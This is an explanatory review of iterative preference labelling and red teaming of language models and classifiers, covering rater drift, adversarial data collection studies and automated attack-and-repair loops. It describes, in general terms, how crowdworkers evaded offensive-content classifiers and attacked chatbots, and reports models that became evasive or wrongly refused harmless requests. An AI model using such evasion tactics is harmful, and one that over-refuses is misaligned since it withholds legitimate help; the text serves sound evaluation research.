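Pooling probably helped mostly because it provided more labels. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 labelled comparisons, while the others had 1,000. Spreading 1,000 labels over all the rounds helped only slightly, so including older answers does not seem to have mattered much in itself. Combining reward models was more useful when each had 160 million parameters. At that size, maximising their average or lowest score worked almost as well as pooling by the fourth round.

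Starting each round from the previous round's policy carried over that policy's faults. Learners trained this way overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending policies improved average results steadily but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the initial policy avoids these problems, but discards earlier progress and limits how far the learner can develop. Bai's team also restarted from the initial policy.

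Wolf and colleagues also considered whether the process must eventually settle. It would settle if a developer trained a learner against the reward model, collected new labels, retrained the reward model and found it unchanged. The known guarantee that the process moves steadily towards such a point holds only if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the learner's behaviour. Reinforcement learning can turn a small change in reward into a large change in behaviour, so the guarantee does not apply. With human raters, the labels may change as well as the learner's answers.

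### Whether raters keep the same standard

The gold model applied the same scoring rule in all four rounds, so the simulation could not test whether human labels from different rounds mean the same thing. Contrast effects are one reason they might not. Bai and colleagues raised a similar possibility when the scores of some older models came out closer together than in their previous work. They thought the main cause was a change in how the models chose words, but added that crowdworkers' expectations might have changed, because the workers had by then mostly been talking to better models.

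People may also discover what they want only by looking at answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers grade a language model's attempts to pick out names from tweets. The developers were using EvalGen, a tool that writes automatic checks and selects those that best match a person's grades. They needed criteria to grade the attempts, but couldn't work out those criteria without grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift.

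People's criteria drifted in two ways. Some people added a criterion after seeing a new type of bad answer, and some reinterpreted a criterion they already had. For example, two people began by failing any answer that included a word that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the words be proper nouns. Five of the nine people showed both kinds of drift.

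The study shows that people's criteria change as they grade, but it doesn't test whether the criteria get stricter as a learner improves, because all the answers came from one unchanging system. In the proper-noun example, the criteria became looser. The researchers expect a change of model to cause further drift. They also doubt that longer grading sessions would settle the criteria, because people were adapting them to the particular answers they were grading.

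Nie and colleagues found that new labels did not make their reward models worse at predicting old ones, and they credit this to nearly constant guidelines. But a written guideline can stay the same while raters read it differently, as happened with "proper nouns". The team also adjusted the guidelines after version 12 used too many emojis. A large reward model might also learn to recognise each version's style and apply a different standard to each. Its accuracy on old and new labels would then stay high even if the meaning of "better" had changed.

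### A "good" that equals a "poor"

Suppose the council reviewer compares each summary with the average quality of the assistant's current summaries. She calls a summary "good" if it is at least 10 points above that average, "poor" if at least 10 points below, and "fair" otherwise. The average is 40 in round 1 and 70 in round 4.

| Summary | True quality | Round | Her standard | Difference | Mark |
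|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 1 | 40 | +15 | Good |
| B | 55 | 4 | 70 | −15 | Poor |
| C | 60 | 4 | 70 | −10 | Poor |

A and B are equally good but get opposite marks. If a developer pools the marks and codes them as 1 for good, 0 for fair and −1 for poor, a reward model that cannot distinguish A from B will score both as fair. C is better than A but gets a worse mark, so a reward model trained on the marks may favour the features of A. The old marks would then move the assistant back towards its round-1 writing.

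Pairwise choices avoid this conflict because the reviewer's standard doesn't affect which of two summaries she prefers. She prefers A to a round-1 summary of quality 35 under either standard, and in round 4 she prefers C to B.

These choices still don't show how the rounds compare with each other. The usual reward-model formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 30 points to every round-1 score would leave every prediction about pairs within a round unchanged. A real reward model scores all text with the same parameters, which restricts such shifts, but it would be relying on general patterns in the text, without any human judgement that connects the two rounds. A direct comparison between A and C supplies that judgement. Meta obtained such comparisons between neighbouring rounds by showing raters answers from both the new model and its predecessor.

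Pairwise choices do not help if the reviewer's priorities change. Suppose she prefers an accurate but clumsy summary to a fluent but slightly wrong one nine times out of ten in round 1, but only once in ten in round 4. With equal numbers of labels from each round, the pooled preference is 50%, and the reward model learns to score the two summaries equally, which matches her view in neither round. If later batches are much larger, the reward model learns the later preference. In the Llama 2 project, the first four batches contained about 6% of all the comparisons and the last four about 55%.

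This narrows what remains untested in Wolf's support for pooling. The gold model's labels were pairwise choices, so they would have changed if its priorities had shifted, but not if its standard had risen equally for every answer. Researchers could rerun the simulation with a gold model that weights accuracy less and fluency more with each round, and check whether pooling still beats using only the newest labels. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes a form of DPO for this kind of problem, whose model of human choice allows preferences to drift over time.

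### Re-rating old answers

A developer can measure a shift by asking current raters to mark some old answers again. Suppose the reviewer scores each summary by how far it is above or below her standard, and in round 1 she gave a set of summaries an average of +2. If she gives the same summaries an average of −28 in round 4, her standard has risen by 30 points, and the developer can subtract 30 from the other round-1 marks before pooling them with the round-4 marks. This works only if the shift is about the same for every kind of summary, which it wouldn't be if she had become stricter about prose but not about accuracy.

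In a large-scale example from research on synthetic speech, *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) had 304 people rate samples from nine competitions held between 2008 and 2020, along with some newer systems, in a single test. Within each competition, the systems' new average scores correlated with the old ones at 0.91 or higher. The scores typically differed by 0.23 to 0.77 points on a five-point scale, depending on the competition, so rankings were much more stable than absolute scores. But the new listeners were native speakers of Japanese rating English speech, and they heard each sample among systems from many different years, so the change can't be attributed to standards rising over time.

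Scores for individual samples were less consistent than scores for whole systems, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.87 in the competitions that had kept sample-level scores. A developer should therefore estimate the shift from many old answers and several raters. Nie and colleagues found that noise from a single rater can hide a reward model's improvement. When they tested reward models against one annotator's label per pair, training left accuracy between 59% and 60%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, training raised it from 67% to about 71%.

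Re-rating old answers alongside new ones can exaggerate a shift, because a weak summary from round 1 may look even worse among strong ones from round 4. Raters who remember an answer may hide a shift by repeating their earlier mark. One of Shankar's participants twice failed an answer they did not think was bad because they wanted to stay consistent with their earlier grades. The researchers call this "good labeling practice, perhaps, but not good for alignment".

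*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for labels that change over time. These can reveal a shift, but the developer still has to decide which standard to keep. If the reviewer marks an old summary down only because the assistant usually does better now, the developer can make a fixed adjustment to the old mark. If she marks it down because it omits the vote counts, which she has since learned councillors need, a fixed adjustment won't work, and she has to check each old summary for the counts.

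## Red teaming against the current model

Raters in an RLHF project judge the answers the project sends them, whereas a red teamer chooses the inputs. She writes a message, reads the learner's reply and uses it to decide what to try next, and her employer judges her by the failures she finds. When the council reviewer marks 50 summaries drawn at random, her view of the assistant affects only her marks, but if the council asks her to find minutes that the assistant summarises wrongly, it also affects which minutes she sends. After watching the assistant handle budgets correctly for a week, she will probably stop sending budgets.

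A person who looks for a rare fault can find many cases of it in the time a random sample takes to produce one. But her examples cover what she thinks are the learner's weak points, and they may look nothing like its normal work. Researchers have studied this trade-off by showing people a model's responses while they write examples for it.

### Build, break and fix

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, used red teaming to improve a classifier that labels chat messages as safe or offensive. Their method is a loop:

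1. Build: the team trains a classifier on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.
2. Break: crowdworkers write messages that they consider offensive but the classifier marks as safe.
3. Fix: the team retrains the classifier on the Wikipedia comments and all the messages that got through.
4. The team returns to step 2 with the new classifier.

Workers immediately saw the classifier's verdict on each message. They had two tries to earn each point, up to a maximum of five, and the points had no cash value. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. The team collected 1,000 successful messages in each of three rounds. In a fourth round, workers wrote the next reply in a conversation instead of a single message.

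| Round | Messages that got past the original classifier | Messages that got past both classifiers | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | – | 4.56 |
| 2 | 75.8% | 31.1% | 2.56 |
| 3 | 83.2% | 18.3% | 1.6 |
| 4 (conversations) | 94.5% | 76.8% | 2.89 |

By the third round, workers scored about a third as many points as in the first. The retrained classifiers had probably improved, since workers had not become worse at fooling the original one, which let through slightly more of their messages than before. Dinan and colleagues found the messages they collected clearly offensive, so this increase probably wasn't because workers were writing milder messages.

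The attacks became easier again in the fourth round because the classifier had learned only from single messages, and a reply that is harmless by itself can be cruel as an answer to what came before. The reported success rate and average score for that round are inconsistent. If 76.8% of messages got through, two tries per point should have given an average score of about 4.7. The same calculation comes close to the reported scores in the first three rounds, so one of the fourth-round figures may be wrong.

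People wrote less obvious attacks when they could watch the classifier respond. The team also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, and 18.2% of these contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% of the first-round attacks and 1.2% of the third-round attacks. Workers trying to beat the classifier turned instead to negation, figures of speech and remarks that are offensive only to someone who knows certain facts about the world.

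Dinan and colleagues measured the results with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a classifier catches most offensive messages and rarely flags harmless ones. On attacks from all three rounds, the classifier trained on attacks scored 67.6, compared with 41.8 for one trained on messages that people wrote without a classifier to attack. The second classifier did better on messages of the kind it was trained on, scoring 88.0 compared with 83.7 for the first.

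On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the classifier trained on attacks caught slightly more of the offensive ones than the original did (86% against 82%), but about 29% of the comments it flagged were harmless, compared with 15% for the original and 18% for the classifier trained on the other messages. A team that looked only at the workers' falling scores would have missed the rise in false alarms.

### Questions written with and without a model

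In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) report a randomised experiment on a different task, in which 741 crowdworkers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answers. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to try to fool a model called BERT, to try to fool one called ELECTRA, or to write questions without a model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions. Workers with a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay.

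The researchers then built training sets of 11,330 questions each. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample of the same workers' questions, including ones that had not fooled BERT, and a third came from the workers who had no model. The table shows how often another model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a sample of all attempts | Trained on questions written without a model |
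|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (numerical reasoning, also written to fool a model) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped on tests that people had also written to fool a model, but hurt on most others. When the team trained BERT instead of RoBERTa, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside test sets. Successful attacks were usually worse training data than a random sample of questions from the same workers, so developers who keep only successful attacks may be discarding useful data. The disadvantage of adversarial questions shrank when the team added the new questions to 23,100 ordinary ones, which suggests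 using attacks to supplement ordinary data.

Workers trying to fool BERT wrote fewer questions beginning with "when" or "who" than workers without a model did. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions, they wrote 103 "when" questions and 182 "who" questions, compared with 148 and 220 from workers without a model. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that workers noticed BERT answering such questions well and switched to other kinds. Only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", but that number is low partly because BERT is good with dates and the set excludes every question it answered correctly.

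The experiment does not show how much of this change came from watching. Workers with a model saw its answers and earned a bonus for its mistakes, while the other workers did neither. Another group that saw the answers but earned no bonus would separate the two effects.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when the model keeps learning from the attacks, whereas Kaushik's workers faced models that never changed. Crowdworkers read one of ten passages and wrote sentences that either definitely followed from it or did not. Some wrote without a model, some tried to fool a fixed model, and some tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Each condition ran for 20 rounds and produced 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 passed a check by other workers.

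The team trained a model on each collection and tested it on 979 sentences that experts had written about the same passages, without a model in the loop. The model trained on ordinary data did best for the first four rounds and then levelled off. By the end, the model trained on data from the updated condition was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. The model trained on data from the frozen condition scored between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2% on the same test.

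Workers in both the frozen and the updated condition earned bonuses for fooling the model, so the bonus can't explain the difference between these conditions. That difference is the best evidence here that seeing the current learner matters. Workers who faced the updated model wrote sentences with increasingly complex grammar, while complexity stayed roughly constant in the other two conditions.

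Some of the gain was specific to the model that workers had attacked. When the team trained a different model, ALBERT, its accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with the frozen-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with updated-model data than with ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for the attacked model.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Kaushik's because they ran more rounds. A small set of hard and varied examples contains too few of each kind for a model to learn from, and later rounds fill the gaps. Ordinary data led early on in their experiment, which fits this explanation. But the total number of examples can't be the whole reason, since Kaushik's team trained on 11,330 questions and Wallace's on only 6,911 sentences from the updated condition. Wallace's examples were much more concentrated, with about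 700 per passage compared with about three in Kaushik's study.

The tests also differed. Wallace's experts wrote about the ten passages the model had trained on, while Kaushik's outside tests used other texts and other kinds of question. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside test sets, the model was about as accurate as before the experiment, whichever of the three collections it had trained on. The studies therefore disagree less than they first appear to, because neither found that adversarial data generally improved performance on ordinary material from elsewhere.

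Ten passages and one task are a narrow basis for advice about large projects. The researchers used so few passages so that the model would improve quickly, imitating years of data collection on a small scale. Data from the updated condition cost about twice as much per example. Both studies date from 2021 and used models far weaker than today's, so they are better evidence about how people choose their attacks than about how much a current model would improve.

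### People attacking chatbots

Someone testing a chatbot can ask about anything, and people often disagree about whether the reply is a failure. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large project at Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks. Testers chose a topic, wrote a short plan and chatted with an assistant. At every turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and these choices became training data for a reward model. At the end of the chat, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

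The team assigned testers at random to models of different types and sizes, without telling them which. One type generated 16 replies and showed the tester only the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. It was the hardest type to attack, but the researchers thought this was because it tended to be evasive. Attack success rates will fall if a model becomes less willing to answer.

The reward model's scores showed that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend. When other people reviewed 1,000 of the attacks, their agreement with each other and with the original testers was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49.

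Contrast effects may also have shifted the testers' ratings, since a mildly rude reply could look like a success after an hour with an evasive model. Ganguli and colleagues did not test for this. Contrast effects should have less influence on which of two replies a tester picks as worse.

The project also shows why developers use testers who can adapt to the model's replies. In the team's earlier work, instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made its responses to a fixed set of test prompts noticeably less toxic. But the instructed models were no harder for live testers to attack than models without the instruction. The researchers suspect the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a conversation with someone trying to cause trouble.

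Even so, the crowd left large gaps. About 50 people made 80% of the attacks. Pay depended on the number of conversations, and some testers reused one template, changing a word or two each time. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, although their training data included code. Staff at Anthropic found a successful type of role-play attack that was missing from the crowd's data. Some testers asked for dangerous technical instructions, but the researchers did not know whether those testers had the expertise to judge how harmful the answers were.

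### Pressure for novelty

Professional red teamers face different incentives. In *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One recalled a manager who told testers to use their imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any strategy documented online. This may be a sensible way to find new faults, but it relies on the old fixes still working. A tester who follows it will not notice if a later round of training brings back an old fault.

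Knowing the learner well can also narrow a tester's ideas. Another interviewee said testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults the training method suggests, which makes them less creative and leads them to test where the developers have already prepared defences. Some testers had little freedom to begin with. One worked from a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat any of them.

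Some employers did not want the attackers to succeed. Red teaming often began only after a product was finished, when a serious finding could delay its release. Two interviewees described hints or orders from managers to let the defending team win. In one case, testers had reached the internal controls of a weather-prediction system, and the defenders could not fix the weakness. Leaders first saw publicity value in the fabricated disaster reports the testers had produced, but later ordered the testers to stop. The number of successful attacks would have fallen after that order even though nobody had fixed the weakness.

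In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused collections of attacks. Twenty described red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts. The researchers conclude that practitioners value finding new ways to break a model more than learning where, how and for whom a failure would matter.

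Of the 22 interviewees, 19 had studied only single-message attacks, although Dinan's fourth round had shown in 2019 how much a conversation can change the result. The interviewees rarely designed tests around particular users, such as children or older people, and none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. They also disagreed about what counts as a successful attack. Some would include a case where the model agrees to a dangerous request but gives useless instructions, and others wouldn't.

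The two interview studies show why the mix of attacks can change for reasons unrelated to the model. Pay per conversation encourages testers to repeat a trick that works, while academic prestige and managers' instructions encourage them to look for new ones. Both kinds of test may leave out ordinary users with everyday problems. The studies can't show how common these pressures are, because neither sample was representative. Ren and colleagues found participants through social networks and referrals, and of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 15 were PhD students and only three were from industry.

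### Automated attacks and repairs

Developers can replace the human tester with another model. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write attacks that combine a topic, an assumed identity, a goal and a style of argument. When an attack succeeds, the program becomes more likely to reuse those components and to choose others of the same kind. It tests the reward model as well as the learner, and the team then retrains both on the failures it finds.

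The learner was a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The program found a weakness in 63.5% of its attempts in the first round and 4.3% in the second, after the repair. The learner's share of safe answers also rose on two collections of harmful requests written by other researchers, from 75% to 95% on HarmBench and from 79% to 97% on StrongReject. So the program's success rate did not fall only because the learner had memorised its attacks.

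The repair modestly raised the share of harmless requests that the learner wrongly refused, from 7% to 10%. When the team left out the training examples meant to discourage such refusals, the share reached 19%, but the learner also got its best StrongReject score, 99%. Anyone who looked only at safety scores would therefore have chosen the version trained without those examples.

Liang and colleagues describe the remaining 4.3% as mostly ambiguous cases and warn that trying to eliminate them would make a model too cautious. They did not run further rounds to test this, but the experiment with the missing examples makes the warning credible. Their program can test only what can be built from its ingredients. It sends single text messages, so it does not test long conversations or the use of software tools. Human testers may get bored or worry about their manager, which the program does not,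 but it can also stop producing new attacks.

### Safer model or exhausted tester

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that make the learner fail. It depends on how the learner handles each kind of attack and on how often the tester tries each kind. With two kinds,

success rate = w · p₁ + (1 − w) · p₂

where w is the share of attempts that use the first kind, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each kind succeeds.

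Suppose the council reviewer attacks the assistant with two kinds of minutes, some containing contradictory figures and others in which councillors amend a motion several times before they vote. At first, each kind causes a false summary half the time. The developer then trains the assistant on the contradictory figures, and attacks of that kind now succeed only 5% of the time. For this same trained assistant, the reviewer will report an attack success rate of 5% if she sends only contradictory figures, 14% if she sends them 80% of the time and amended motions the other 20%, and 50% if she sends only amended motions.

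The failure rate can therefore fall because the tester is repeating old attacks, or stay steady even though the model has improved, because she has switched to new ones. The rate is also a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet a failure, since they do not choose their inputs to cause one.

The older experiments contain useful controls. In Wallace's study, the workers' success rate stayed roughly constant over 20 rounds against the frozen model but fell against the updated one. Both groups of workers had equal time to run out of ideas, so the updates probably caused the fall. In Dinan's study, new attacks kept getting past the original classifier, while the retrained classifiers caught more of them. In both cases the learner had improved against the attacks people were making, but Dinan's workers succeeded more often once they could use a conversation, and Wallace's model did no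 better on outside tests.

These results may not carry over to a company where the same few people attack a product for months. It could check by having both its experienced testers and newcomers attack the old and new versions without knowing which is which. If the experienced testers still break the old version but not the new one, the new version is more resistant to the attacks they know. If they now struggle with the old version too, they have probably run out of ideas or lost motivation. If newcomers break the new version much more often than the experienced testers do, the experienced testers have missed some of its weaknesses.

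The newcomers should include people who know the product's users and subject matter, because another group with the same background might well try the same things. The company would also need to use one definition of success throughout and judges who do not know which version produced each reply. Mixing in some harmless requests would show whether needless refusals had increased.
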